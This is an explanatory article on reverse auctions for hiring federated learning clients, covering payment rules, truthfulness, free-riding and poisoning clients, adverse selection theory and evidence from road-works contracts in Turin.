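# Reverse Auctions for Selecting Federated Learning Clients, and Whether Low Bids Attract Unreliable Participants

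## How federated learning works and how a reverse auction hires its clients

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. A server sends the model to the owners, each of them trains it a little on its own data, and the server merges the results. Google introduced the method to improve its phone keyboard's predictions while leaving people's typing on their phones. Hospitals and banks have since adopted it.

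The owners, usually called clients, spend computing time, electricity and bandwidth on this work, and many want money for it. One way to set the price is a reverse auction, in which the clients compete as sellers. Each names the sum it would accept, and the server favours the lower offers. Governments hire road builders in much the same way, but a server cannot inspect the data behind the model updates it buys as a government can inspect a road. A low offer may come from an efficient client, or from one that does bad work or none.

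### One round of training

In *Incentive Mechanisms for Federated Learning*, Tu, Zhu and colleagues (2021) describe federated learning in three steps: the server broadcasts a starting model, the selected clients train it on their own data and upload the results, and the server combines the uploads into a new model. The last two steps repeat in rounds until the model reaches a target accuracy.

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *FWeb3*, put this into symbols. In round *t* the server picks a set of clients $N_t$ and sends them the model's weights $W_t$, the long list of numbers that fix how the model behaves. Client *i* works out from its own data $D_i$ which way each weight should move to reduce the model's error, shifts the weights a small step in that direction, and repeats this a set number of times. It then returns its altered weights, $W_{t+1}^{(i)}$. The server averages them by data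 size, a rule that goes by the name FedAvg:

$$W_{t+1} = \sum_{i \in N_t} \frac{|D_i|}{\sum_{j \in N_t} |D_j|}\, W_{t+1}^{(i)}$$

Here $|D_i|$ is the number of training examples client *i* holds. Suppose a hospital with 8,000 scans returns 0.30 for some model weight and a clinic with 2,000 scans returns 0.50. The new value is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.34. The rule doesn't account for the quality of the scans. The server also has to rely on the count each client reports, so a client that overstates its data counts for more in the average.

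The server need not use every client in every round. Choosing the set $N_t$ is called client selection, and here the server uses an auction to make this choice.

*Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2025) distinguishes two settings by the type of client. In "cross-device" learning, each client is a person's device, there are very many of them, and a technology company with access to the whole user base runs the system. In "cross-silo" learning, each client is an organisation such as a hospital or a bank, and there are far fewer. An auction needs enough sellers to compete, so it suits a crowd of phones or sensors better than five hospitals that already know each other.

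### Why clients want payment, and what the server cannot see

Taking part uses a client's computing power and bandwidth. It also carries some privacy risk even though the raw data stays with the client, since an attacker posing as a participant may learn about other people's data from the shared model. The benefit is often late and uncertain, and everyone shares it. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya (2025), in *Incentive-Based Federated Learning*, describe a hospital with excellent records that has little reason to spend its resources helping participants with poor ones. Kuo and Yadav's interviews with practitioners support this, finding that the clients with the least or worst data often gain the most from a shared model.

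Federated learning is designed to keep data with the clients, and in medicine or finance the law may require this. The server therefore cannot directly check how many examples a client has, whether the labels are correct, or what the training cost. It receives only a bid before training and a set of model weights afterwards.

### One auction from start to finish

Designs differ in detail, but a reverse auction for clients runs roughly like this:

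1. The server announces the task (the model, the kind of data it needs, the amount of training) and the budget.
2. Each interested client estimates its cost and sends a sealed bid, one that the other clients cannot see. The bid names a price and often some terms, such as how much data the client will use.
3. The server applies its selection rule to the bids. The plainest rule takes the lowest bids until the money runs out.
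4. The chosen clients train and return their updates, either for a single round or for the whole task.
5. The server assesses the updates, for example by checking how much each one improves the model's accuracy. It can add this contribution score to a running record, the client's reputation, for use in later auctions.
6. The server pays. Under the simplest payment rule, pay-as-bid, each chosen client gets exactly what it bid.

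The last two steps do not always come in that order. *Intelligent Agents for Auction-based Federated Learning* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical arrangement in which an auctioneer stands between buyers and sellers, and the winning sellers receive their money before training begins. Tu and colleagues note that slow payment may put clients off. But for a server concerned about quality, paying early has a worse drawback, because a bad assessment can then only hurt the client's chances next time, which doesn't matter to a client that does not plan to come back.

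A reverse auction also assumes one buyer and many sellers. Tang and colleagues consider this unrealistic because several servers would compete for the same clients in an open market. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2023) argue nearly the opposite in *Federated Learning Incentive Mechanism under Buyers' Auction Market*. In their view, as more devices become able to do the work, clients stop being scarce and the server gains the stronger bargaining position. The more this is the case, the harder clients have to compete on price.

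### Four kinds of unreliable client

"Unreliable" clients can have quite different motives. A client may have poor data, with too few examples, wrong labels, or records very different from the cases the model will be used on. It may do the training honestly without knowing that its data is flawed.

A dropout is a client that accepts the job but leaves before returning its update, perhaps because a phone lost its connection or a car drove out of range. In the standard synchronous scheme, the next round starts only after the server has every update, so one missing client can hold up the others. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya criticize many payment schemes for assuming that nobody leaves mid-round.

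Free-riders collect the payment without doing the training. The simplest method is to return the server's model unchanged. A more careful free-rider adds a little random noise first, or subtracts one round's model from the next to produce something that resembles a real update. According to Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya, training usually still converges with free-riders present but produces a worse model, and a server that tests updates on held-out data can have trouble detecting them.

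A poisoner deliberately sends harmful updates to make the model fail. Yan and colleagues distinguish free-riders, who want the reward for the least possible effort, from classical attackers, who want to damage the model. Threatening to withhold payment is therefore a sensible way to deter free-riders but a weak deterrent to poisoners, who may be willing to work at a loss. It is unknown how many clients of each kind a real auction would attract, and Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya offer no estimate.

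### What designers ask of an auction

Three properties recur in this literature. Client *i* has cost $c_i$, bids $b_i$ and receives payment $p_i$. It gains $p_i - c_i$ if the server hires it and zero otherwise.

Individual rationality means that a client bidding its true cost never loses by taking part. If $b_i = c_i$ and the server hires the client, then $p_i \geq c_i$. Without this guarantee, sensible clients would decline to take part.

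Truthfulness means that no client can gain by bidding anything except its cost, whatever the others bid. Tu and colleagues use the word more broadly, to cover honest reports of the resources a client contributes as well as its costs. Auction rules most often provide the narrower kind, about cost alone, and the word has that meaning from here on.

Budget feasibility means that the payments total no more than the server's budget *B*, so $\sum p_i \leq B$. Tu and colleagues call this "budget balance". Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya use that term for a slightly different condition, that the server pays out no more than it earns. They list keeping an auction within a budget while also making it truthful and fair as one of the open problems.

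None of these conditions mentions the quality of the work. An auction can satisfy all three and still spend its entire budget on free-riders.

### A pool of six clients

A made-up example illustrates the danger and will also help compare rules later. Six clients compete for the job, and the server has a budget of 10. Each client bids exactly its cost, and the server pays each winner its bid. Reputation runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect record.

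| Client | Cost (and bid) | Reputation | Hired by lowest bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 1.0 | yes |
| B | 4.5 | 0.9 | no |
| C | 4.8 | 0.8 | no |
| D | 2.4 | 0.3 | yes |
| E | 1.5 | 0.1 | yes |
| F | 1.0 | 0.1 | yes |

The server takes the lowest bids first, hiring F, E, D and then A, which brings the running total to 1.0, 2.5, 4.9 and then 8.9. Hiring B would bring it to 13.4, so the server stops. D, E and F have poor records, and they receive 4.9 of the 8.9 spent. If all four clients hold equal amounts of data, FedAvg gives D, E and F three quarters of the weight in the new model. The server could have hired A and B, the two clients with the best records, for 8.5.

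Every client in this pool has bid its true cost, so a truthful auction would not change who comes first in the queue. D, E and F bid low because the work costs them little, and a free-rider's costs are low because it skips the training. Under-bidding means bidding below cost, as C would if it bid 2.0 to get hired when its cost is 4.8. The server would then hire F, E, C and D for 6.9 and have too little left for A.

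The pool is built on the assumption that cheap clients have bad records, which need not hold. Yang and colleagues assume nearly the reverse. In their model, more efficient clients have lower costs for a given improvement in accuracy, so a low cost is a good sign. Even so, a "price first" rule did badly in their simulations. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, with ten clients hired, the rule left the server with about 18% less net value (the value it places on the accuracy gained, minus payments) than their own scheme did, and also less than a randomised auction did. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, the shortfall against their scheme was only about 4%. Their scheme sets each client's workload and payment as well as screening clients by reputation, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to bad cheap clients.

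### How common such auctions are

Auctions are a standard option among researchers. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya compare twelve incentive schemes, five of which use an auction, and call the reverse auction the most common type in federated learning. They chose the twelve schemes themselves, so the count doesn't measure how common auctions are in the literature. *A Service-Oriented Adaptive Hierarchical Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (2025) sorts existing methods into four families, based on games, auctions, contracts and reinforcement learning.

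The evidence for 2026 is thinner and comes from papers that describe the field only in passing. *JSAM* (2026), on paying clients for their loss of privacy, calls auction theory "a prominent approach". *FedMark-FM* (2026), on markets for adapting large general-purpose models, notes that researchers have widely studied rewards based on the Shapley value, a game-theory formula that pays each member of a group according to its average contribution. It also warns that classical truthful mechanisms assume the buyer can observe things that it cannot observe in that setting.

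Documented deployments that hire clients by reverse auction are hard to find, though undocumented ones may exist. Yan and colleagues report that Flower and FedML, two widely used software frameworks for federated learning, have no built-in way to pay clients. Their own framework, which they ran across a real wide-area network, pays clients according to their measured contributions, without bidding. Tang and colleagues point to one online system, Hierarchical Auctioning in Crowd-based Federated Learning, as a "possible example" of an open auction marketplace. *Designing Federated Learning Marketplaces* (Arisdakessian, Wehbi and colleagues, 2026) presents a design that combines reverse auctions with a reputation system and supports it with experiments.

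The best evidence about current practice comes from interviews that Kuo and colleagues held between May and September 2025 with 21 people who work on federations of organisations. Eleven of them discussed systems already in successful use. All 21 said their projects run on legal contracts between organisations with an established relationship. These contracts cover data, training and penalties for breaking the terms. Clients and platforms were not actively considering the incentive schemes in the research literature. Only one interviewee had seen anyone estimate contributions in a real setting, and that was a group of academics using a separate system. Several liked the idea of a marketplace where data owners set their own prices, but Kuo and colleagues write that none exists in practice yet for federated learning. The interviewees came mostly from healthcare and finance, with more from the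 United States than elsewhere, and the study excluded networks of phones and sensors.

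## Setting the payment rule, and when bidding below cost pays

In a reverse auction, the server decides how it will select and pay clients before it asks for bids. Pay-as-bid gives clients reason to exaggerate their costs. Critical payment removes that reason by paying each selected client the highest amount it could have bid and still been selected. Neither rule makes it profitable to bid below cost for the payment alone.

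### Pay-as-bid and the margin above cost

Under pay-as-bid, a chosen client with cost $c$ and bid $b$ gains $b - c$. If $P(b)$ is its chance of winning a place with that bid, its expected gain is

$$(b - c)\,P(b).$$

A higher bid increases a client's profit if it wins but lowers its chance of winning. A client that bids exactly its cost gains nothing whether it wins or loses, so a sensible client adds a margin. Economists call this shading the bid.

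Client D, one of the pool of six, has a cost of 2.4. If D thinks it has an 80% chance of a place with a bid of 3.0, 60% at 3.5 and 30% at 4.0, its expected gains are 0.48, 0.66 and 0.48, so 3.5 is the best of the three. A bid of 2.0 might raise its chance to 95%, but D would lose 0.4 every time it won, an expected loss of 0.38.

The same reasoning covers any bid below cost. *Equilibria and Learning in Modular Marketplaces* (Bhawalkar, Dean and colleagues, 2025) studies sellers who post prices to a buyer with a fixed budget. It rules out bidding below cost in a footnote, because such a price can never bring a seller a positive gain, so a price equal to cost is always at least as good.

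### What the server loses when clients add margins

When clients add margins to their costs, the lowest bidder need not be the client with the lowest cost. In *At What Cost?*, Palazzotto and Cristi (2026) study how much this can raise the winner's cost when a buyer awards a single job to the lowest bidder and pays the amount bid. They divide the winner's expected cost in the worst equilibrium by the expected lowest cost among the bidders. An equilibrium is a situation in which no bidder could gain by changing only its own bid. A ratio of 1 would mean that the cheapest supplier always wins.

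If costs can range from $\underline{c}$ to $\bar{c}$ and bids have no upper limit, the worst value is $R = \bar{c}/\underline{c}$, the same as if the buyer always hired the most expensive supplier. The bad equilibria arise when all suppliers expect the others to bid very high. If all bids are at least some large sum $L$, a supplier that bids $L$ is certain to win and gains $L - c$. A higher bid wins less often but earns more when it wins, and Palazzotto and Cristi choose the spread of bids so that these two effects cancel and no supplier prefers one bid to another. As $L$ grows, the differences in cost become tiny beside the bids, so expensive suppliers bid almost exactly as cheap ones do, and each of $N$ suppliers wins about one time in $N$. With one supplier of cost 1 and nine of cost 10, the winner's average cost approaches 9.1.

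A ceiling that rejects bids above $\bar{c}$ lowers the worst value to $1 + (R-1)/e^2$, which is about 2.2 when the highest cost is ten times the lowest ($R = 10$). A lower ceiling reduces it further, provided the buyer can get the job done elsewhere at cost $\bar{c}$ when every bid is too high. For $R = 10$, the best fixed ceiling is about six times the lowest cost, which gives a worst value of 1.67. For $R = 100$, the best fixed ceiling lowers the worst value from 14.4 to 4.1. Keeping the ceiling secret or drawing it at random can improve on the best fixed ceiling by at most a constant factor, under a mild condition on how the buyer draws it.

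These are worst cases over all cost distributions, and a typical auction may do much better. They also concern a single winner, while a federated server hires many clients. Bhawalkar and colleagues study a buyer with a budget and several sellers, where the buyer's selection rule matters a great deal. Suppose the budget is 1, and many sellers with no costs each offer an item worth about 1. If the buyer always takes the most valuable set it can afford, every seller can ask for the whole budget, and no seller can win by cutting its price alone. The buyer then gets one item when it could have had all of them.

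Ranking sellers by value per unit of price avoids this. Bhawalkar and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium the buyer then gets at least a share

$$\frac{(1-\lambda)^2}{2-\lambda}$$

of the best possible value, where $\lambda$ is the largest cost as a fraction of the budget. The share approaches one half when every cost is small. In the pool of six, C's cost is 48% of the budget, and the guarantee shrinks to about 18%.

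Neither result solves the quality problem. Palazzotto and Cristi count an outcome as efficient when the supplier with the lowest cost wins, regardless of the quality of its work. Bhawalkar and colleagues assume that the buyer knows what each seller's work is worth, which a federated server usually does not know.

### Critical payment and the two conditions for truthfulness

The alternative is to pay clients in a way that makes their own bids irrelevant to what they receive. Singer (2010), in *Budget Feasible Mechanisms*, states the conditions, a theorem of the economist Roger Myerson. When each seller's only secret is its cost, and losers receive nothing, an auction is truthful exactly when:

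1. A lower bid never costs a client its place. If the server hires a client at some bid, it would also hire it at any lower bid, given the same bids from everyone else.
2. The server pays each chosen client its threshold, the bid at which it would have stopped winning.

The "hire the three lowest" rule meets the first condition, but more elaborate rules may not. Singer points out that a buyer who compares a step-by-step selection with the single most valuable seller, and takes whichever is better, can end up dropping a seller because that seller lowered its price. Designers therefore have to check the condition for each new rule. *CARE* (2025), a design in which several servers with budgets hire from one pool, includes a lemma that a winner who bids lower still wins if the auction's cut-off price stays the same.

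With both conditions in place, it takes four steps to show that under-bidding cannot gain.

1. Fix the other clients' bids. By the first condition, client $i$ has a threshold $\tau$: the server hires it if it bids below $\tau$ and not if it bids above. By the second, every winning bid brings the same payment, $\tau$.
2. Suppose the client's cost is below $\tau$. An honest bid wins and gains $\tau - c$. A lower bid also wins, and gains the same.
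3. Suppose its cost is above $\tau$. An honest bid loses and gains zero. A lower bid that is still above $\tau$ also gains zero. A bid below $\tau$ wins a place, but the payment doesn't cover the cost, and the client loses $c - \tau$.
4. If its cost equals $\tau$, it gains zero whether it wins or not.

Over-bidding fails for a similar reason. It either changes nothing or makes the client lose a place that would have paid more than its cost. This holds whatever the other clients bid, so a client does not need to guess its rivals' bids.

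### The rule at work on six clients

Suppose the server hires the three lowest bidders and pays each the fourth-lowest bid. If everyone bids honestly, it hires F, E and D. The fourth-lowest bid is A's, so each receives 4.0.

Now let C, whose cost is 4.8, bid 1.2. The server hires F, C and E. The fourth-lowest bid is now D's 2.4, so C receives 2.4 and loses 2.4. The table shows C's gain for various bids under each payment rule when everyone else bids honestly.

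| C's bid | Hired? | Gain under pay-as-bid | Gain under critical payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 3.0 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 2.0 | yes | −2.8 | −2.4 |
| 1.2 | yes | −3.6 | −2.4 |
| 0 | yes | −4.8 | −2.4 |

C never gains from its low bid, which also reduces what other clients earn. D loses a place that would have earned it 1.6, and the pay of E and F falls from 4.0 to 2.4.

Under critical payment, the server pays 12.0 for three clients whose costs add up to 4.9. Pay-as-bid would cost 4.9 only if all three bid honestly, which they have no reason to do. If they knew A's bid, each would ask for just under 4.0, and the total would again be close to 12.

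The larger difficulty is that 12.0 exceeds the budget of 10. Singer's paper addresses this problem and gives a simple rule for clients of equal value. The server sorts the bids from lowest to highest and finds the largest number $k$ for which the $k$-th bid is at most $B/k$. It hires the $k$ lowest bidders and pays each the smaller of $B/k$ and the next bid. In the pool, the third bid, 2.4, is below 10/3, but the fourth, 4.0, is above 10/4, so the server hires F, E and D and pays each 10/3, or about 3.33, for a total of 10. The auction remains truthful, and it always hires at least half as many clients as the server could afford if it knew every cost. Here it hires three, while a server that knew the costs could have hired four.

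The remedy also works when competition is thin. If only three clients bid for three places, each would win at any price, so there is no highest winning bid to set the payment threshold. *An $O(\log \log n)$-approximate budget feasible mechanism for subadditive valuations* (2025) therefore requires a finite threshold for its payment rule. Singer's payment never exceeds $B/k$, so the threshold stays finite. Under the plain fourth-lowest-bid rule, the server would have to announce a maximum bid.

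### When a client gains something besides the payment

Step 3 of the proof counts only the payment and the cost. Some clients get something else out of taking part. Call this outside gain $g$, and suppose that the client receives it only if the server hires it. Its total gain is then

$$\tau - c + g = \tau - (c - g),$$

so it behaves exactly like a client whose cost is $c - g$. The theorem still holds, with $c - g$ in place of $c$.

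If C has an outside gain of 5 from taking part, its net cost is 4.8 − 5 = −0.2, so it would pay up to 0.2 to be hired. The server accepts no negative bids, so C's truthful bid is zero. The server hires C, F and E and pays each 2.4, and C gains 2.4 − 4.8 + 5 = 2.6. If C had bid its cost of 4.8, it would have gained nothing. C's best move in a truthful auction is now to under-bid, meaning to bid far below what the work costs it. Any outside gain above 2.4 would be enough to get C hired.

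Poisoners have this kind of outside gain. In *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025), they change the label on every example before training, so that in a set of handwritten digits each 3 is labeled a 4. The server knows what fraction of its clients are malicious but not which ones.

Critical payment somewhat favors such a client. Suppose C is a poisoner that values the damage at 3. Under pay-as-bid, bidding zero guarantees it a place but leaves it 1.8 worse off, and to do better it must guess how high it can bid and still win. Under critical payment, it can bid zero without giving up any pay and end up 0.6 better off.

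Honest clients can have outside gains too. A clinic may want the finished model for its own patients, and if the server shares the model only with clients that took part, the clinic gains more than its fee from being hired. If the pattern in Kuo and colleagues' interviews holds in an auction, some of the clients with the best reason to bid near zero will be those whose data helps least. A client may also take a loss now to build a reputation that earns it more later.

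### When a client does less than it sold

Outside gains change what a client wants. Free-riding and shirking change what the client sells, and no rule about prices can detect that.

*Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) models effort as all or nothing and assumes clients care only about their expected payment minus the cost of their effort. Suppose C plans to free-ride, which costs it 0.1, and truthfully bids 0.1. The server hires it at 2.4, so C gains 2.3. If C had planned to train properly, it would have bid 4.8 and lost.

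A client can also bid honestly, win, and then cut corners. Economists call this moral hazard: the buyer cannot see how hard the seller works after they have made the deal. In *A Contract Theory based Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (2021), a client chooses an effort $e$ between 0 and 1, and its training cost is $\frac{a}{2}e^2$, where $a$ measures how expensive effort is on its machine. If the server has already settled on a payment $p$, the client gains

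$$p - \frac{a}{2}e^2,$$

which is largest when $e = 0$. It makes no difference whether the auction set $p$ by pay-as-bid or by critical payment. The paper's own scheme pays only if the trained model passes a test, and so ties the reward to effort.

A truthful auction therefore reveals the cost of the work each client intends to do, which may not be the work the server wants. If the server checks nothing, the relevant cost for a client is that of the least work it can get away with. A truthful bid is thus no evidence of quality, and how often low-cost clients do poor work is a separate, empirical question.

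### Two truthful auctions for federated learning

*A Truthful Procurement Auction for Incentivizing Heterogeneous Clients in Federated Learning* (Zhou, Pang and colleagues, 2021) presents AFL, an auction designed for clients such as phones that may be free for only part of the training. Each client may submit several bids. Each bid specifies a price, the rounds in which the client is available, how many of those rounds it can join, and how thoroughly it will train in each one. Thoroughness matters because less thorough training means more rounds for everyone.

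The server tries every possible number of rounds. For each number, it repeatedly picks the bid with the lowest price per unfilled round it covers, until every round has enough clients. It then chooses the number of rounds with the lowest total cost. Zhou and colleagues simulated 1,000 clients with five bids each, at prices between 10 and 50, and 20 clients per round. Total cost was 10% lower than under a simpler greedy rule, 40% lower than under an earlier online auction, and 75% lower than under first come, first served. They reported costs, payments and running time, but not the accuracy of any trained model.

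AFL's payment rule is not quite truthful, although Zhou and colleagues claim it is. It pays each winner the next-lowest bid at the step when the server picks it. With the pool of six and three places in a single round, the server picks F first and pays it E's bid of 1.5, then pays E 2.4 and D 4.0. If F bids 3.0 instead of its cost of 1.0, the server picks it third and pays it 4.0, so F gains 3.0 instead of 0.5. The proof treats F as losing if it bids above 1.5, but F loses only that step and can still win a later one. The fourth-lowest-bid rule avoids this problem because it pays every winner the final threshold. In this example, the flaw rewards only bidding above cost. If C bid 1.2, which is below its cost, it would receive 1.5 and lose 3.3.

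AFL relies on clients to report their own quality, meaning how thoroughly they train. The argument that they won't exaggerate depends on the server refusing to pay any client that falls short. Yet Zhou and colleagues concede in their conclusion that a server may not be able to find out how thoroughly a client trained.

Some newer designs are built to be only approximately truthful. In *Privacy as Commodity*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) train neural networks to choose clients and set payments in a market where clients sell some of their privacy. During training they penalise the networks for regret, the most that a client could have gained by misreporting. Like the proof for critical payment, their design assumes that clients don't collude. If one operator ran both A and D in the pool of six, it could raise A's bid from 4.0 to 4.5 and collect 4.5 for D.

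Tan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Term Client Selection for Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, include data quality in the auction. Their clients are smart vehicles with uneven data. One car may have seen hundreds of stop signs and no roadworks, for example. Each client tells the server how many examples it holds of each category. The server tracks how much training each category has had and gives higher quality scores to clients that can fill the gaps. It then selects the group with the largest total of quality minus energy cost.

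Payment follows the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, which leaves each winner with a gain equal to the amount its presence adds to that total. Suppose two clients compete for one place. The first has quality 6 and energy cost 2, and the second has quality 5 and cost 3, so they would add 4 and 2. The server hires the first and pays it 6 − 2 = 4, which leaves it a gain of 2. The payment doesn't depend on the energy cost the winner reports, so it has no reason to misstate that cost. (The server delivers the payment as a fixed reward minus a deposit that it collects in advance, partly to discourage clients from leaving early.)

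The winner's payment rises one for one with its quality score. If the first client could raise its score from 6 to 8 by inventing examples, it would receive 6 instead of 4. Tan and colleagues argue that clients can't know which lies would raise their payment, because they see neither the running tally nor each other's data. A category also loses value per example when a client claims too much of it, so a poorly chosen lie could lower the client's score. This makes it harder to profit from lying, but it doesn't prove that honesty is a client's best strategy.

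The design did well in simulation, though none of the reported experiments includes a client that lies about its data. Tan and colleagues hired 10 of 100 clients per round, except on a small set of traffic-sign images, where they hired 4 of 20. With CIFAR-10 divided unevenly among the clients, the final model reached 56.7% accuracy, against 54.5% for random selection and 49.4% for an earlier auction that groups similar clients and takes the best bids from each group. On the traffic signs it reached 81.5%, against 73.5% for random selection. On MNIST it needed 19 rounds to reach 95% accuracy, while the best rival method needed 35.

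## Do low bidders do worse work?

A truthful auction gets each client to reveal its cost, but a low cost can come from an efficient machine or from careless work. Long before federated learning existed, economists asked when a buyer should fear careless work from low bidders. They have since looked for it in road repairs and military supplies.

### Why the cheapest seller may be the worst

Manelli and Vincent (1995), in *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms*, consider sellers who know the quality of what they offer and a buyer who does not. If better work costs more, a client that trains on all its examples and checks its labels needs a higher price than one that does neither. The careless client can bid lower and still make a profit, and the buyer hires it because it can't see the difference in quality. In the working-paper version, Manelli and Vincent (1992) conclude that auctions won by the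 lowest bidder typically deliver the lowest quality.

Economists call this adverse selection. It can happen without any under-bidding, so a truthful payment rule is no protection against it.

### How much better the expensive seller has to be

A small difference in quality doesn't make the cheap seller a bad buy. Let $v(c)$ be what a seller of cost $c$ is worth to the buyer, in money. The buyer's net gain from hiring that seller is

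$$v(c) - c - \frac{F(c)}{f(c)}.$$

Here $F(c)$ is the share of sellers whose cost is at most $c$, and $f(c)$ measures how many sellers have a cost close to $c$. *Optimal Procurement with Quality Concerns* (Lopomo, Persico and Villa, 2022) calls the last term the information rent, which is the extra money sellers receive because the buyer doesn't know their costs.

If a server offers 0.50 to each of 10,000 clients whose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 5,000 accept. Raising the offer to 0.51 attracts 100 more, but the server must also pay the original 5,000 an extra 0.01 each. Those raises total 50, or 0.50 per new client. Each new client is also paid about 0.50, so it costs the server about 1 in total, twice the client's own cost.

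With costs spread evenly like this, $F(c) = c$ and $f(c) = 1$, so the buyer's net gain is $v(c) - 2c$. The buyer gains more from low-cost sellers if value rises by less than 2 for each extra unit of cost, and more from high-cost sellers if it rises by more than 2.

The buyer can't just hire the highest bidder, because then every seller would bid high. Any rule that gets sellers to bid their true costs must give a lower-cost seller at least as good a chance of being hired as a higher-cost one. *Optimal Procurement Design* (Zhang, 2025) shows that, under this constraint, the best rule is to pick a seller at random if the buyer's net gain rises with cost throughout. If the net gain falls with cost throughout, the best rule is an auction that pays the winner the second-lowest bid, with a ceiling on bids.

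Manelli and Vincent reach a similar result by having the buyer make take-it-or-leave-it offers to the sellers one at a time, in some order. If the offer covers the highest possible cost, the first seller accepts, whatever its quality.

The table shows the buyer's expected gain under the two rules for one job. Costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average seller is worth 1.5 in every row. The auction pays the winner the second-lowest bid, and the random pick pays 1, which covers any seller's cost.

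| Extra value per unit of cost | Auction, 2 sellers | Auction, 9 sellers | Random pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 1.30 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Extra bidders help the buyer in the top two rows by pushing the price down, but they hurt in the bottom row, because the cheapest of nine sellers is usually worse than the cheapest of two and the loss in value outweighs the saving. Lopomo and colleagues show more generally that when the net gain rises with cost among the cheapest sellers, a large enough crowd of bidders makes a plain auction worse. An open call to thousands of phones creates a crowd of that size.

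The threshold of 2 depends on how costs are distributed. If expensive sellers are more common, with $F(c) = c^2$, the information rent is $c/2$ and the threshold drops to 1.5. The threshold also depends on whether the goal is to benefit the buyer or society. For society, the payment is only a transfer, so the more expensive seller is the better choice whenever value rises by more than 1 per unit of cost. With the original threshold, if value rises by between 1 and 2 per unit of cost, the buyer does better with the auction, even though it picks the seller that creates less value after costs.

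A seller's value to the buyer need not rise at a steady rate with the seller's cost. In one example from Lopomo and colleagues, $v(c) = 4c - 2c^2$, which rises by more than 2 per unit of cost only for sellers with costs below 0.5. Competition causes trouble only among these low-cost sellers, and the proposed remedy, the "lowball lottery auction", sets a lowest permitted bid. Zhang gives an example of the reverse, in which a buyer wants a machine that takes a long time to break down and value rises fast only among sellers with costs above about 0.62. Competition among the low-cost sellers does no harm in this case, and a plain auction earns the buyer slightly more than a random pick, 0.413 against 0.394.

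These models describe a buyer that hires one seller, but a federated server hires many clients whose contributions overlap. A second client with the same kind of data adds less than the first, so the threshold is best treated as a rough guide.

### When a low cost is a good sign

The argument holds only if $v(c)$ rises with cost, and in federated learning it may not. A new phone trains the same model on less electricity than an old one. A company whose machines sit idle at night loses little by lending them then. In these cases participants with lower costs do equally good work, so the buyer should prefer the lowest bidder.

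Good data may not raise the cost of training either. A hospital that labeled its scans carefully did so for its own patients and has already paid for that work. Training on 1,000 well-labeled scans takes the same computing time as training on 1,000 badly labeled ones.

Other features of federated learning, however, tend to make low bidders worse contributors. Training on more examples takes longer, which raises a client's costs. Detailed, accurate records may also expose more about the people in them, so a client that holds them may want more money for the privacy risk. Free-riders have the lowest costs because they skip the training.

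Lopomo and colleagues show that a buyer that sees only bids should consider the average quality of sellers at each cost, regardless of individual exceptions. Suppose half the clients with a cost near 1 are efficient phones worth 8 to the server and half are free-riders worth nothing. The server must value each at 4. Whether it should worry about low bids depends on the mix of efficient phones and free-riders among low-cost clients.

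They also show how low bidders can do worse work when clients choose their own effort. In their example, effort $e$ runs from 0 to 1, and the work costs a seller $1 - t(1-e)$, where $t$ is how much it saves per unit of effort it cuts. The seller also expects to pay a fine of $(1-e)^2$ for poor work, so its total cost is lowest at $e = 1 - t/2$. A seller with $t = 0$ saves nothing by skimping, so it does the full job at a cost of 1. A seller with $t = 1$ does half the job at a total cost of 0.75, including the fine. The second seller wins a lowest-bid auction by doing less work, even though both face the same schedule of fines.

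### Evidence from public contracts in Turin

Local authorities in Italy used to award most road works by an "average bid" rule. Each firm offered a discount on a maximum price. The rule automatically excluded the largest discounts and gave the job to a firm closer to the average. Firms tried to guess what the others would guess, and the outcome was close to a lottery. In January 2003, after a collusion scandal, the Municipality of Turin switched to hiring the firm with the largest credible discount, and the County of Turin followed two months later. The national government challenged both reforms in court, and almost no other authority could copy them until 2006.

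Decarolis (2013), in *Awarding Price, Contract Performance and Bids Screening*, compared changes in results in Turin with changes in similar authorities that kept the old rule. The contracts were simple jobs, mostly roadworks, with maximum prices between €300,000 and €5 million.

| Effect of the switch | Municipality | County |
|---|---|---|
| Winning discount, as % of maximum price | up 12 to 14 | up about 8 |
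| Cost overruns, as % of maximum price | up 4 to 7 | about a third as large, not significant |
| Delays, as % of contract time | up 19 to 39 | about a third as large, not significant |
| Days taken to choose a winner | up 24 to 34 | up 35 to 59 |

Later price increases in the Municipality offset much of the initial saving. The share lost was half or more according to Decarolis's summary, but between a third and a half according to the detailed estimates. Even so, the reform lowered the final cost of a project by about 8% of the maximum price in both places.

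The difference between the two authorities may come from screening. When a discount looks implausibly large, an authority's engineers can ask the firm to justify it and reject the bid if the answer doesn't convince them. Decarolis measures screening by the number of days between opening the bids and naming a winner. After the switch, that number rose almost twice as much in the County as in the Municipality. The County saw no clear decline in performance, but its initial savings were more than a third smaller. Firms that expect screening have less reason to offer extreme discounts, which weakens price competition. Decarolis estimates that even the longest delay would have cost only about €19,000 in engineers' wages, against a saving of €80,000 to €100,000 per contract.

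Only two authorities changed their rules, and they differ in other ways. Counties, for example, rely more on state funding, so they have less room to absorb overruns. The effect on prices remains in the robustness checks, but the effects on overruns and delays are no longer statistically significant when Decarolis adds controls such as a separate time trend for each authority.

Small buyers also struggled to screen bids. When Italy required lowest-price awards for larger contracts in late 2008, small authorities complained that they lacked the staff to check bids. In 2011 the government allowed the old rule again. A federated server that hires clients for hundreds of rounds could spread the cost of such checks more easily than a town that awards a few contracts a year.

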